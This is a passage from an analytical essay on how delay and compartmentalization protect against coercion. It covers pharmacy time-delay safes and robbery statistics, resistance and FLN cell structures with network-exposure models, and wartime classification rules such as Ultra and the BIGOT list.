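Alberta copied the rule and required all its pharmacies to have delay safes by 1 July 2022. The Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (2023) reports 89 pharmacy robberies in Calgary in 2021, 58 in 2022, and 3 in 2023 up to 26 September. In all three of the 2023 robberies, staff had left the safe open. The police had also set up an online chat group where pharmacies could share descriptions of robbers and their vehicles, so the safes were not the only new measure.

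Ontario announced its own rule on time-delay safes in pharmacies in March 2023. Pharmacy robberies in Toronto had risen from 49 in 2021 to 123 in 2022, according to CTV News' *Special safes led to a dramatic drop in pharmacy robberies in Toronto*. CP24's *Police say pharmacy robberies plummeted in Toronto* (2024) reports 60 robberies in the first months of 2023 and 10 in the same months of 2024.

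The most recent Ontario figures come from Peel, the region next to Toronto. Peel Regional Police's *Peel Police Crime Prevention Efforts Lead to Drop in Pharmacy Robberies* (2025) reports that robberies fell by 59 per cent in 2023 and another 75 per cent in 2024, a combined fall of about 90 per cent. But they had risen by 234 per cent in 2021 and 400 per cent in 2022, so Peel still had about 1.7 times as many pharmacy robberies in 2024 as in 2020. Three-quarters of the attempts in 2025, up to early November, were unsuccessful.

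The American pharmacy chain CVS began installing time-delay safes in Indianapolis in 2015, when the city had a high rate of pharmacy robbery. The Arizona Attorney General's *AG Brnovich Partners with CVS Health to Reduce Pharmacy Robberies* repeats the company's own figures of a 70 per cent fall in robberies at the Indianapolis stores with the safes, and a 50 per cent fall at CVS pharmacies across the 21 states and the District of Columbia where the company later introduced them. The figures come without counts, dates or a comparison with other pharmacies, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall would have happened without the safes.

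### Safes that staff leave open

Staff face the same delay as a robber each time they need a narcotic for a prescription. In Alberta some pharmacists at first resented the wait, and leaving the door open is the easiest way to avoid it. A robber who finds the safe open doesn't have to wait either, as in the three Calgary cases.

Ontario inspectors have found this problem in many forms. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Ensuring Compliance with the Time-Delayed Safes Policy* lists open safes, narcotics on counters and in drawers, override codes, delays under five minutes and missing signs. Some pharmacies had no delay safe at all, and some managers had signed false declarations that they had installed one. The Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police's *Time-delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented* announced in April 2024 that all of the province's more than 4,900 pharmacies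 had reported using the safes, but the accuracy of such reports depends on the managers who make them. False declarations also create the danger that Crow and Bull described, because a robber who discovers that one pharmacy's sign is a bluff may not believe the signs at others.

### How much of the fall the safes explain

Authorities tend to adopt these rules after a surge in robberies, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one even without intervention. This probably explains part of the fall in Toronto and Peel. It is a less likely explanation for Calgary, where robberies fell from 89 to 3 in under two years, or for similar falls in several cities that adopted the rule at different times. The safes and their signs probably caused a large part of the decline, but their share can't be measured because other measures were introduced alongside them.

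The evidence on signs alone is less encouraging. Clarke and McGrath cite a 1988 study by Hunter, which found that Florida convenience stores with signs about a drop safe or time-release safe, and about the clerk's limited access to cash, were no less likely to be robbed than stores without such signs. Owners may have put up signs where robberies were already common, which would hide a real benefit. The signs may also deter less in convenience stores because a robber can still quickly take the cash in the till, whereas a pharmacy can lock up all the narcotics a robber came for.

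Crow and Bull came closest to a clean test. They matched 120 convenience stores in southern California on robbery history and other features, split them into two groups of 60, and tossed a coin to decide which group would get a prevention programme. From January to August 1975, the stores with the programme had 40 robberies and the others had 57. Crow and Bull call the difference significant, though a simple two-sided test on those totals gives about a one-in-ten chance of a gap at least that large if the programme had no effect. The programme combined signs about low cash and the drop safe with staff training, clearer windows and better lighting, so the trial could not isolate the effect of the safe.

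*Effectiveness of Crime Prevention Through Environmental Design (CPTED) in Reducing Robberies* (Casteel and Peek-Asa, 2000) reviewed studies of robbery prevention in shops and other businesses. It found that most programmes reduced robberies, but here too nobody could tell which components were responsible for the reduction. Only Crow and Bull's study was a randomised trial. Casteel and Peek-Asa also warned that businesses and researchers may be less inclined to publish failures.

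Robbers might also switch to other targets. A province-wide rule stops them from simply choosing another pharmacy, and Ontario applies its rule even to pharmacies that stock no narcotics, but robbers could still turn to other kinds of shop. Clarke and McGrath report that Australian robbers said in interviews that they would do so, and that subway robberies in New York may have risen slightly after exact fares and locked fare boxes nearly ended robberies of bus drivers. But Clarke had found no sign that robbers in Victoria moved between banks and other premises. Pharmacies account for so few robberies that a shift to other shops would be hard to detect in a city's totals.

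A shift from robbery to burglary is harder to rule out. Andresen and colleagues thought it unlikely but could not measure it, because the police records in British Columbia did not let them identify pharmacy burglaries. Pharmacies are still being burgled. WSOC-TV's *Men tied to over 100 pharmacy burglaries, chase, attempted home break-in* (2026) reports the arrest of two men whom investigators linked to more than 100 cases in the Carolinas. Nothing in the report suggests that delay safes led them to burglary. Even if some robbers did switch, staff would benefit, because they would not be there to be threatened during a night-time break-in.

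### Injuries to staff

A robber has less reason to hurt someone who can't speed up the safe, but he may lash out when he realises he will leave with nothing. The figures from the betting shops and pharmacies don't cover injuries. Crow and Bull had hoped to measure violence, but it was too rare in their 120 stores to analyse.

The most relevant evidence comes from Faulkner and colleagues' study of convenience-store robberies in Virginia in 1995 and 1996. About 12 per cent of clerks were injured in stores without a drop safe, 9 per cent in stores with a drop safe that robbers could not see, and 5 per cent in stores with a visible one. The difference between a hidden safe and none could easily be chance. The pattern fits Schelling's point that an inability to comply helps only if the coercer can see it. But stores with visible safes were also more likely to have trained their staff and to keep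 little cash in the till, so the safes may not be the reason for the lower injury rate.

A clerk with a drop safe can still hand over the cash in the till, but a pharmacist may have nothing the robber wants outside the time-delay safe. Robberies in which the robber got nothing are therefore especially relevant to pharmacies. Amandus, Hendricks and colleagues examined police reports from four American states in *Convenience Store Robberies in Selected Metropolitan Areas*. The risk of injury to an employee was 20.7 per cent when the robber took no money and 10.3 per cent when he took between $1 and $999. The risks of severe injury, meaning a trip to hospital or death, were 9.0 and 1.0 per cent.

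Employee resistance may explain these figures, which otherwise look bad for delay safes. An employee who resists is more likely both to get hurt and to stop the robber from taking anything. Amandus and colleagues had no data on what employees did, but Faulkner and colleagues found that 52 per cent of clerks resisted in robberies where no money was taken, against 8 per cent where it was. About a third of those who resisted were injured, compared with 4 per cent of those who did not. From these rates alone, one would expect about 19 per cent of clerks to be injured when the robber got nothing and 6 per cent when he got money. The actual figures were 15 and 6 per cent.

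Resistance could therefore explain the whole difference. If so, a pharmacist who cooperates but cannot open the safe early runs little extra risk. This conclusion is tentative because the amount taken was unknown for about half the clerks, and neither study separates employees who refused to hand over money from those who were unable to.

Advice meant to deter robbers can also endanger employees. Crow and Bull told clerks to come out from behind the counter when the store was empty, so that a robber would lose time bringing them back to the till. CCentral, a news site for the convenience-store trade, reports that Katherine DeCelles and Maryam Kouchaki later studied videos of real robberies and found that robbers were significantly more likely to injure or kill employees who were away from the register when the robbery began.

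The total number of injuries depends on both the number of robberies and the danger of each one. If the worst reading of Amandus and colleagues is right, and a robbery in which the robber gets nothing is twice as likely to injure an employee, delay safes would still reduce injuries wherever they cut robberies by more than half. Robberies in Calgary fell by far more than that, while the 50 per cent fall at CVS would leave the number of injuries unchanged.

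## Clandestine cells in occupied France and Algiers

A time-delay safe in a pharmacy makes a robber wait no matter what the pharmacist does. Secret organisations have also relied on delay, but a captured member had to provide it by staying silent while the others moved. These organisations also divided themselves into cells to limit how much he could reveal once he talked.

### What a cell member knew

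A member of a well-run cell knew the two or three people he worked with, often only by cover names, and one way to get a message to their leader. He didn't know who gave the leader orders, who belonged to other cells, or how many cells there were. The leader knew his subordinates and his contact further up, so his arrest was more dangerous than theirs.

A cut-out is an intermediary who keeps two parties unknown to each other. If a courier carries messages between a wireless operator and a saboteur who have never met, neither of them can lead a captor to the other. The courier knows both, so his capture would be the most dangerous of the three, but if he disappears in time, the captor cannot use him to trace the others. A place could also serve as a cut-out. *Gathering of Human Intelligence in Counter-Insurgency Warfare* (Pierre, 2009) reports that shopkeepers in Algiers took in messages for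 the rebels.

The Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British wartime agency that sent agents into occupied Europe, asked captured agents to try to say nothing for 48 hours. In the film *The Battle of Algiers* (1966), a French colonel tells his officers that the rebels' organisation requires captured members to stay silent for 24 hours. The film is a drama, but Saadi Yacef, who had commanded those rebels, played himself in it. Neither organisation expected its members to stay silent indefinitely, and Abu Zubaydah described a similar assumption in Al Qaeda.

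If an arrested member stays silent for a day or two, much of what they know goes out of date. The address where a comrade was sleeping is worthless to the interrogators two days later if the comrade has heard about the arrest and left. The group can also change its passwords and meeting places in that time, but a comrade's face, real name and family home remain useful to the interrogators. The delay helps only if somebody notices the arrest and the people in danger have somewhere to go.

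A fixed hold-out period protects the network and may make silence easier to bear, since the captive knows when he can stop. But it also gives the captor a reason to hurry, which probably makes the captive's first hours worse. The colonel in the film uses the 24 hours to justify torture. The historian Raphaëlle Branche (2007), in *Torture of terrorists?*, found that French army directives in Algeria recommended questioning prisoners immediately after capture. General Raoul Salan, the commander-in-chief, wanted these interrogations to be "as vigorous as possible".

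### Forty people in a tree

Suppose an organisation has four levels, with one leader and three direct subordinates for everyone above the lowest level. Each of its 40 members (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) knows only his own superior and direct subordinates. The captors interrogate everyone they find, and each captive gives up each of his contacts with probability p before that contact can get away.

Someone several links from the first captive is safe unless everybody in between gives up the next person. At a distance of six links, the chance of that is p multiplied by itself six times. If the captors start with a person at the bottom, 1 other member is one link away, 3 are two links away, 3 are three away, 8 are four away, 6 are five away and 18 are six away. The expected number of others exposed is therefore

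p + 3p² + 3p³ + 8p⁴ + 6p⁵ + 18p⁶

| Chance that a captive gives up each link | Others exposed if the first captive is at the bottom | Others exposed if the first captive is the top leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 8.2 | 15.8 |
| 0.9 | 23.9 | 29.7 |

An arrest at the bottom of the organisation exposes about 2.6 other people when p is 0.5 and about 24 when p is 0.9. The number rises so steeply because nearly half the organisation is six links away, and the captors reach each of those people less than 2 per cent of the time at 0.5 but more than half the time at 0.9. Even captives who eventually talk can protect others by holding out a little longer. If that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7, about 16 fewer people are exposed.

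One timely escape can save even more people. Suppose p is 0.9, but the leader two levels above the captive hears of the arrest and escapes. The captors can then reach at most the captive's immediate superior and two colleagues, and on average they reach 2.5 people instead of 24.

Real organisations rarely follow a strict tree. People recruit their friends, share flats and meet more often than the work requires, which creates links between members whom the tree doesn't connect directly. If all 40 people knew one another, a p of 0.5 would be enough to expose almost everyone.

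### The fall of Prosper

SOE's Prosper circuit had many of these short cuts. Spartacus Educational's *Prosper Network* dates its beginnings to 1942, when Yvonne Rudellat and Andrée Borrel went to France to prepare the way for its leader, Francis Suttill. He arrived on 1 October to organise resistance in and around Paris. Two wireless operators followed, Gilbert Norman in November and Jack Agazarian in December. By June 1943 Prosper was the biggest resistance circuit in France.

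The Prosper circuit's size would have mattered less if its parts had been separate. Agazarian alone sent messages for about two dozen agents, some of them from other circuits. Suttill, Norman and Borrel met often, although each of them knew enough to lead the Germans to much of the organisation.

Henri Déricourt, a former French air force pilot, had even more contacts. SOE sent him back to France in January 1943 to find landing grounds and receive agents arriving by air. He worked mainly for Prosper, and Spartacus Educational says that he arranged flights for more than 67 agents over the next few months. *The Fall of PROSPER*, on the intelligence history website Coldspur, says that he was soon telling the Gestapo everything that was going on, so the Germans had no need to capture or force him.

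On 21 June 1943 the Germans captured Rudellat, a local organiser named Pierre Culioli, and two Canadian agents who had just parachuted in. They also found messages in the group's car for other agents. By 24 June they had arrested Borrel, Norman and Suttill in Paris, and the arrests spread through the circuit over the summer. Coldspur writes of scores of victims in the French resistance, while other accounts put the arrests in the hundreds. The Germans later executed Suttill, Norman and Borrel.

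Déricourt had let the Germans copy letters that agents sent home on his flights, and German officers said after the war that they showed the copies to prisoners during interrogations. A prisoner who believes that his captors already know everything has little reason to keep protecting a secret. By several accounts, either Norman or Suttill then agreed to reveal where the circuit kept its weapons in return for a promise to spare its members, which the Germans did not keep. Historians disagree about which of them made the bargain and whether there was one at all.

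The Germans also used Norman's wireless set to send messages to London in his name. SOE had given its operators security checks, small features of a message whose absence was meant to warn London that the operator was in enemy hands. When a message arrived without one of Norman's checks, London took the omission for a mistake rather than a warning and told him to be more careful, which in effect told the Germans what was missing.

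### Who was to blame for Prosper

Coldspur's *The ‘Prosper’ Disaster* divides writers on the Prosper circuit's collapse into two camps. One, which includes the authorised historians, blames poor security and bad luck and plays down Déricourt's treachery. The other blames decisions made in London. *PROSPER*, by the circuit leader's son, Suttill, lists some of the postwar stories about the collapse: that the British sacrificed the circuit to make the Germans expect an invasion, that MI6 betrayed it out of jealousy, or that Churchill met its leader and deliberately misled him. Suttill rejects the idea of a British deception, while Coldspur thinks the official account excuses too much.

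The disagreement extends to basic facts, such as where Suttill was in mid-June 1943, days before his arrest. Coldspur's *Prosper’s Flit* compares five books on this point. A French military court tried Déricourt in 1948 and acquitted him after a former SOE officer testified in his favour.

Poor security and treachery may both have contributed to the arrests. Déricourt could tell the Germans whom to watch, and the contacts between members then determined how far the arrests spread. Stricter compartments would probably have reduced the losses after 24 June, but they would have given less protection against Déricourt, because anyone who receives agents from aircraft sees their faces. Such an informer can also remain hidden, since his side may attribute the arrests to something else. Coldspur suggests that the Germans probably attributed their success to detecting illicit wireless sets.

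The theory that the British deliberately sacrificed the circuit would need support from documents showing that someone in London planned it. The collapse itself is weak evidence, because a large circuit whose leaders all knew one another could collapse just as quickly by accident.

### The pyramid in Algiers

The National Liberation Front (FLN), which was fighting for Algeria's independence from France, had a structure much closer to the tree. Pierre, a French officer who wrote his study at a US Marine Corps college, takes his description from Roger Trinquier, one of the colonels who helped destroy the organisation. The FLN divided Algiers into three regions, the regions into sectors, and the sectors into a total of 34 districts. Each district had a military unit of 35 men and a separate political organisation of 127. The FLN had an estimated 1,200 fighters and 4,500 political activists in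 the city.

Yacef broke the military side into cells of three. Each cell had no contact with other cells and reached its chief only through letter boxes, places where one person left a message for another. Separate teams made, delivered and planted the bombs.

In January 1957, after months of shootings and bombings, the civil authorities gave General Jacques Massu police powers over Algiers. He had about 12,000 men, including 3,200 paratroopers. The soldiers sealed off the Casbah, rounded up suspects and tortured them systematically. Some prisoners disappeared. The name "Battle of Algiers" is misleading, as openDemocracy's *Battle of Algiers historical truth and filmic representation* points out, because there was no sustained street fighting.

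Pierre reports that the paratroopers killed 200 rebels and arrested 1,827 people between 20 January and 31 March, and puts these losses at about a fifth of the FLN's forces. But 2,027 people would be more than a third of the FLN's estimated 5,700 members, so either many of those arrested did not belong to the FLN or it was larger than estimated.

The encyclopedia article *Battle of Algiers (1956–1957)* says that the FLN's losses also cannot be established accurately because so many people vanished. Paul Teitgen, the secretary general of the Algiers prefecture, later put the number of disappeared at just over 3,000. Teitgen, whom the Gestapo had tortured nine times during the Second World War, had offered to resign in March 1957 in protest at the army's actions.

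### Why the cells gave way

Cells work best against a captor who has to trace the network from a single prisoner. Massu's men made hundreds of arrests, so they could start from many places at once. In the 40-person tree, with p at 0.5, a single arrest at the bottom exposes the top leader one time in eight. If the captors start with one person from each of the nine bottom cells, they reach the leader about 64 per cent of the time and expose, on average, about 14 of the 31 people they have not yet arrested.

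The army also made it harder to hide after a comrade's arrest. Trinquier's men gave each block of the city a letter and each group of houses a number, and issued identity cards that tied every inhabitant to an address. Barricades and about 180 daily patrols restricted movement. A day's warning was less useful to a rebel who could not cross the city and whose absence from home might attract attention.

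By early April the army had dismantled the bomb network and captured Larbi Ben M'hidi, a member of the FLN's national executive, whose other members had left Algiers. Soldiers had executed him, though the army announced that he had killed himself in his cell. The FLN reorganised, and on 3 June three bombs hidden in lampposts killed three people and wounded 88. Six days later a bomb at a casino killed eight more. Because of these attacks, Branche calls the first campaign an "apparent success".

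Colonel Yves Godard, who took charge of the second campaign, relied more on infiltration. One of his officers, Captain Paul-Alain Léger, sent Muslim agents into the Casbah, many of them relatives of people the FLN had killed or tortured. After arresting most of the FLN's leaders in the city, Léger kept up the appearance of a working headquarters and used it to request reinforcements from rebel units in the mountains. The French seized the reinforcements as they arrived and used what they learned to trace other networks. When the trick became less effective, the French revealed it publicly, and FLN members began to suspect one another. The army captured Yacef on 24 September and killed his lieutenant, Ali la Pointe, on 8 October, which ended the campaign.

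Compartments probably made this deception easier. The units in the mountains had little direct contact with the Algiers headquarters, so they could not easily tell that the French were now speaking for it. London had faced the same problem with messages from Norman's wireless set.

### Did torture break the network?

The people who ran the campaign later disagreed about whether torture had been necessary. Godard said it had not. Massu said in 2000 that the army could have acted differently, though he could not say how. François Mitterrand, then France's justice minister, had written in March 1957 that the army would have been just as effective if it had shown more regard for the law. The British journalist Edward Behr, who did not support torture, thought that Massu could not have won without it.

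Pierre contrasts a brutal first campaign with a lawful and more skilful second one. He concedes that Godard benefited from what the first campaign had achieved, so the two were not independent and the comparison is less useful. The contrast is weakened further by Branche's finding that the army returned to legality only hesitantly from April 1957 and that systematic torture continued.

She accepts that torture led to some arrests and may have stopped some attacks. Nobody can work out from the record how many of these arrests the army would have made without torture, through its census, thousands of searches, paid and unpaid informers, and the sealing of the Casbah. The writer Albert Camus, who grew up in Algiers, thought that torture had perhaps uncovered thirty bombs but had created fifty new terrorists. His numbers were rhetorical, but Pierre agrees that torture drove moderate Muslims towards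 the FLN.

### People who knew nothing

According to Pierre, a large majority of the detainees in Algiers did not know what attacks were coming. Most of those who were tortured eventually gave plenty of false information to make it stop. A captor who acts on false names can make the problem worse by arresting more people who know nothing.

Elsewhere in Algeria, torture was even less closely tied to what victims knew. Branche found that suspected members of urban bomb networks were a tiny minority of the victims. The army far more often tortured civilians it suspected of feeding or sheltering fighters, or merely of having seen them. In January 1957 Salan recommended carrying off a few inhabitants by helicopter, some "selected at random", and questioning them about the local rebels.

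A rough calculation shows why an army might do this. Algiers had about 162,000 Muslim inhabitants at the 1954 census. If 5,700 of them belonged to the FLN, soldiers who picked 20 at random would have had about an even chance of including at least one member, but would also have interrogated about 19 people who did not belong. Such odds would deter a robber, but an army with its own prisons loses little by each attempt, so even a small chance that prisoners know something can seem reason enough to interrogate them.

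Branche goes further and argues that torture in Algeria was "designed chiefly to make people listen", and that getting information was secondary. In her account, soldiers hurt one person to show a family or a village who held power. Ignorance could not protect anybody from that. In Baliga and Ely's model, an interrogator eventually stops because the prisoner's silence convinces him that there is nothing to learn, but someone who tortures to frighten the neighbours has no such reason to stop.

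It is hard to say how often soldiers acted on each motive, because official orders were vague about methods and soldiers had reasons to describe every interrogation as urgent. But a search for bombs does not easily explain the random seizures or the treatment of rural civilians. Belonging to a cell gave captives in Algiers little protection.

### The cost of separation

Making an organisation hard to trace also makes it hard to run. In the 40-person tree, a message between two random members passes through 4.4 links on average. If each link takes a day, because one person leaves the message and another collects it, sending a message and getting an answer takes almost nine days. When one of the three leaders just below the top disappears, the 12 people under him lose contact with the rest. The escape saves them from arrest but leaves them without orders until somebody finds them again. Giving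 members spare contacts would solve this, but would also give captors another route through the organisation.

Several researchers have tried to work out the best compromise. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, treat it as a bargain between secrecy and efficiency. They represent the organisation as a network in which everyone can reach everyone else, at least indirectly, and look for the structure with the highest score

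μ = S × I

Here I measures how easily information travels. It equals 1 divided by the average number of links separating two members, so it is highest when everybody is in direct contact. S measures secrecy as the share of the organisation expected to stay hidden when captors find one member. Multiplying the two gives a low score to an organisation that sacrifices one entirely for the other.

In the simplest version of the model, captors are equally likely to find any member, and then detect each of his direct links with probability p. The best structure is a complete network, with everyone in direct contact, when p is below 0.5, and a star, with everyone communicating through one person at the centre, when p is above 0.5. The two score equally at p = 0.5. The scores for 40 people are as follows.

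| Structure | Average links between two people | Score at p = 0.2 | Score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in direct contact | 1 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Star | 1.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Tree with three subordinates per leader | 4.36 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The tree does badly because this version counts only the captive's direct contacts. A tree and a star of 40 people both have 39 links, so they score the same for secrecy, and the star communicates faster. The ranking changes if the captors also interrogate the people they find. At p = 0.8, arresting an ordinary member of the star then exposes about 25 others on average, because the person at the centre knows everybody. Arresting someone at the bottom of the tree exposes about 14.

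Lindelauf and colleagues get results closer to real cells when they assume that members with more contacts are more likely to be found. The best structures are then rings or wheels with some extra links. If the organisation cares about its slowest line of communication rather than the average, small groups joined at a common centre, like the sails of a windmill, are nearly optimal. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) reports a similar pattern of cells around a central person in calculations for networks of 25 and 40 people.

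Other models focus on captivity or pursuit. Hartnell and Gunther (2009), in *Security of Underground Resistance Movements*, weigh ease of communication against betrayal by captured members. In *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020), a leader designs a network and chooses her own place in it, while an opponent tries to catch her by attacking one member. The solutions include a ring, and a dense core with people around the edge, though the paper acknowledges that no real network has exactly these shapes.

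### Why members tell each other anything

These models treat communication as the only benefit of contact. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) adds trust as a second benefit. Members of a criminal organisation cannot take a cheating colleague to court, so they need another reason to cooperate. If one member gives another damaging information about himself, the second can punish him for cheating. That makes the first member more trustworthy, but also puts him in danger whenever the police catch the second.

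Suppose, using invented figures, that the police have a one-in-ten chance of catching each member directly, and that anyone they catch tells them what he knows. A member faces a 10 per cent risk of being caught if nobody else has information about him. The risk rises to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²) if one partner does, and to about 34 per cent if three do. In the model, a single partner already has enough leverage over him, so further partners add risk without adding trust.

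In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, cells of two work best when members face similar risks. If one member is much harder to catch than the others, it can be better for everyone to give him their information, which creates a hierarchy. If cooperation is worth too little to justify the added danger, members do best to share nothing. Baccara and Bar-Isaac also examine how the police should divide their efforts, given that the organisation will adapt.

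Prosper's leaders may have spent so much time together partly because they trusted one another. They were living under false names among people who might denounce them, and a friend whose loyalty they could judge was valuable. Their friendships also made the arrests in June 1943 more damaging.

In *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (2008), Baccara and Bar-Isaac consider how organisations respond to interrogation. The more information the authorities can extract from a detainee, the more reason an organisation has to keep its members ignorant. Harsher interrogation may therefore weaken the organisation by making cooperation harder, even though each detainee would reveal less and more of them would have nothing to reveal.

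The mathematical models assume that someone designed the organisation for the risks it faces. But Prosper grew through whatever contacts its agents could find, and the FLN built its pyramid in Algiers, where its members already had families and neighbours. The models of network structure also treat a link as equally useful to a captor tonight and next month, although knowledge goes out of date. None of the mathematical models includes the harm to outsiders whom captors mistake for members.

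Testing the models is difficult because nobody can survey a secret organisation while it is operating. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) warns that what researchers know of such networks depends on how observers detected, censored and interpreted the links, and that few have studied the resulting biases. The familiar picture of the FLN's pyramid has this problem because it comes largely from Trinquier and from charts the army displayed at press conferences. The army had filled in those charts partly with the answers of people it had tortured.

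## Classification compartments and the risk of capture

Governments compartmentalize secrets for many of the same reasons the FLN did, but they have options an underground group lacks. They can investigate people before telling them anything, imprison those who talk, and keep those who know the most away from places where an enemy might capture them.

### Clearance, compartment and need-to-know

The United States grades secrets by the harm that disclosure could do. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which still governs classification, sets three levels: Confidential, for information whose release could cause damage to national security; Secret, for serious damage; and Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage. A clearance means officials have investigated someone and judged them fit to see material up to one of these levels. It doesn't by itself entitle them to see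 any particular document, because another executive order, *Access to Classified Information*, also requires an employee to have a need-to-know.

Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is further restricted because it could reveal how the government gets its intelligence. Signals intelligence, satellite reconnaissance and reports from human sources each have their own control system. The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012) describes how someone gains access. An official first confirms that the person's work requires it. Security staff then interview the candidate, who signs a non-disclosure statement that binds for life and receives a briefing on that compartment. Nobody qualifies by rank, title or position alone. An analyst who studies satellite pictures of a shipyard may therefore have no access to intercepted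 messages from the same shipyard, even if a colleague with the same clearance reads them every day.

When someone's duties change, the department cancels their access, but they still remember what they read. The manual's rule on missing personnel therefore covers people with past as well as current access. If any of them is captured, killed or missing, their organisation must urgently report what information the enemy might now obtain. The organisation can usually skip the report for someone killed in action if they died instantly, because they could not have been interrogated.

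The rules are loosest during hostilities, when capture is most likely. If the tactical situation demands it, officials may give any American citizen immediate access and complete the paperwork later.

### Keeping Ultra away from the front

Many of these precautions go back to Ultra, the intelligence that the Allies obtained in the Second World War by breaking high-grade enemy ciphers, especially German ones. If the Germans had realised this, they could have changed their ciphers and cut off the intelligence on every front at once. The U.S. War Department (1943) accepted British rules on handling Ultra as part of an agreement to share the work. The rules warned that a captured document, an intercepted message, a rash operation or any word "revealed by a prisoner of war" could give the source away.

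In the field, Ultra normally went only to the generals commanding armies and air forces, a personal representative of each, and their senior intelligence and operations officers. Recipients could not carry the messages outside headquarters. Orders to lower units had to leave out the exact time and place of any enemy operation that Ultra had revealed. Before attacking a specific target, commanders had to send a reconnaissance flight or patrol so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack.

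Pilots were among the people most likely to be captured, so their briefings could include only details that might have come from aerial photographs or some other source besides the one being protected. A pilot shot down after bombing a convoy could tell his interrogators that a reconnaissance plane had found it, and he would probably believe this himself. Having an answer gave him a better chance under interrogation than a captive who had none.

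The Allies also restricted where people who knew the source could go. Under the 1943 agreement, Americans who worked on German machine ciphers in Britain would not be transferred elsewhere except for very urgent reasons. *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a later history by the United States Communications Intelligence Board, reproduces the fuller rules of March 1944. Under these rules, it was "highly undesirable" to move officers with an intimate knowledge of Ultra to posts where the enemy might capture them. Commanders had to keep the special units that delivered Ultra away from any probable risk of capture. Couriers could not take Ultra papers on air routes where they might be forced to land in enemy or neutral territory.

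These rules protected the secret and, as long as people obeyed them, the people who knew it. An officer who stayed in London was safe from German interrogators even if they knew what he knew, so he didn't have to convince anyone that he was ignorant.

Knowing secrets can endanger a person at risk of capture, as the loss of the American submarine *Sculpin* showed in November 1943. After a Japanese destroyer crippled it, the crew abandoned ship, but Captain John Cromwell stayed aboard and drowned. He was there to coordinate a group of submarines, and he knew about Ultra and the coming invasion of the Gilbert Islands. His Medal of Honor citation states that he feared revealing the plans under torture or drugs. According to USCIB, ordinary submarine commanders in the Pacific received only disguised intelligence, often padded with American slang. If Cromwell had known as little as they did, he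 would have had less reason to stay aboard.

Brigadier General Arthur Vanaman, the intelligence chief of the American Eighth Air Force, knew about Ultra but flew on a bombing raid in June 1944. He had to bail out over France and spent the rest of the war as a prisoner. The Germans apparently never learned the secret from him. They did not suspect it existed, so they had little reason to press him for it. A compartment can protect a captive in this way only while its existence remains secret.

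### What secrecy about Ultra cost

Hiding where intelligence came from could make people distrust it. Until late 1943 the British passed on high-grade decrypts disguised as reports from secret agents. Some recipients guessed the truth. Others threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels", according to USCIB.

In 1944 and 1945, the Americans used Ultra to estimate the size of the German forces facing the French First Army, which was fighting under American control. They could not tell the French commanders why they were so confident in these estimates. The French thought the estimates were far too low and protested indignantly for about six months before they began to trust them.

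The history still concludes that the rules were sound and allowed the greatest possible use of the intelligence. It credits disguise with the US Navy's success against German submarines in the Atlantic, where the Germans decided that the Allies must have better long-range detection equipment. This judgement comes from the board responsible for protecting such intelligence, which would have found it harder to notice opportunities missed because someone had not been told about Ultra.

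### The BIGOT list and Exercise Tiger

The Allies marked their most sensitive papers on the invasion of Normandy with the code word BIGOT, and an officer had to be on the BIGOT list to learn where the landings would take place. Rank alone was not enough. In a much-repeated story, an officer aboard the headquarters ship *Ancon* would not show King George VI what was behind a curtain because nobody had told him that the king was on the list.

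In April 1944, ten of the people on the list went missing during Exercise Tiger, a rehearsal for the landing at Utah Beach. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Exercise Tiger* counts 221 vessels in the force that gathered in and around Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Early on 28 April, German torpedo boats attacked a convoy that had only one escort, sinking two landing ships and badly damaging a third. *D-Day is one of the best known invasions in history* (2019), a post on the British government's History of Government blog, puts the American dead at 749.

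The ten missing officers might have drowned, or a German crew might have picked one of them up. According to History of Government, the officers had copies of the detailed plans, and until searchers found all ten bodies, the Allies considered calling off D-Day. The History Learning Site says that people on the list knew the landing sites but not yet the date, which would have limited what a prisoner could reveal. The Spokesman-Review reports only that General Eisenhower had to keep preparing without knowing whether a captured officer had compromised the plans.

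Ralph Ingersoll, an American officer who worked on the invasion plans, wrote in his memoir *Top Secret* (1946) that the planners seriously considered altering the operation, which would have been a much smaller step than cancelling it. The accounts agree that the Allies feared a capture and recovered the bodies, but the claim that they nearly called off D-Day seems to come from later retellings. The Allies landed on the beaches they had already chosen.

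The search had to account for all ten missing officers. Suppose each had a 2 per cent chance of being alive in German hands, independently of the others. The chance that the Germans held at least one would then have been 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Finding nine bodies would have cut this to 2 per cent, and only finding the tenth could have cut it to zero. Adding people to such a list increases the danger in the same way, since the enemy needs to capture only one.

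The list protected the plans if anyone not on it was captured. Most soldiers in the convoy did not know where they would land, so they could have told the Germans about the rehearsal but not about Normandy. Even that might have helped the Germans, because the Allies had chosen Slapton Sands for its resemblance to Utah Beach. The ten officers gained nothing from being on the list, since their knowledge would have made them more valuable to an interrogator than the men beside them. They had to sail with the convoy because they needed the practice as much as anyone.

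Secrecy about the disaster also continued after the invasion. South Hams Today's *Uncovered documents name missing men of Exercise Tiger* describes decades of local rumours about mass graves in the Devon countryside, and reports that the historian Gary Sterne has since found new records of the missing.

### Travel rules since the war

After the war, the United States and Britain continued to restrict the movements of people with knowledge of signals intelligence. A navy memorandum in USCIB's *Restriction of Travel of Persons having COMINT Knowledge* (1954) shows how strict this could be. The navy did not think it was enough to keep such people out of Communist countries, and tried to control travel to any "trouble spot" where someone might capture or question them. It gave five examples of requests it had refused:

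- a posting to the American military advisory group in Indochina
- patrol flights over a part of the North Atlantic where the Russian fishing fleet was active
- a holiday covering much of the Far East
- a private drive from Naples to Bremerhaven, in northern Germany
- a visit to the American zone of Berlin

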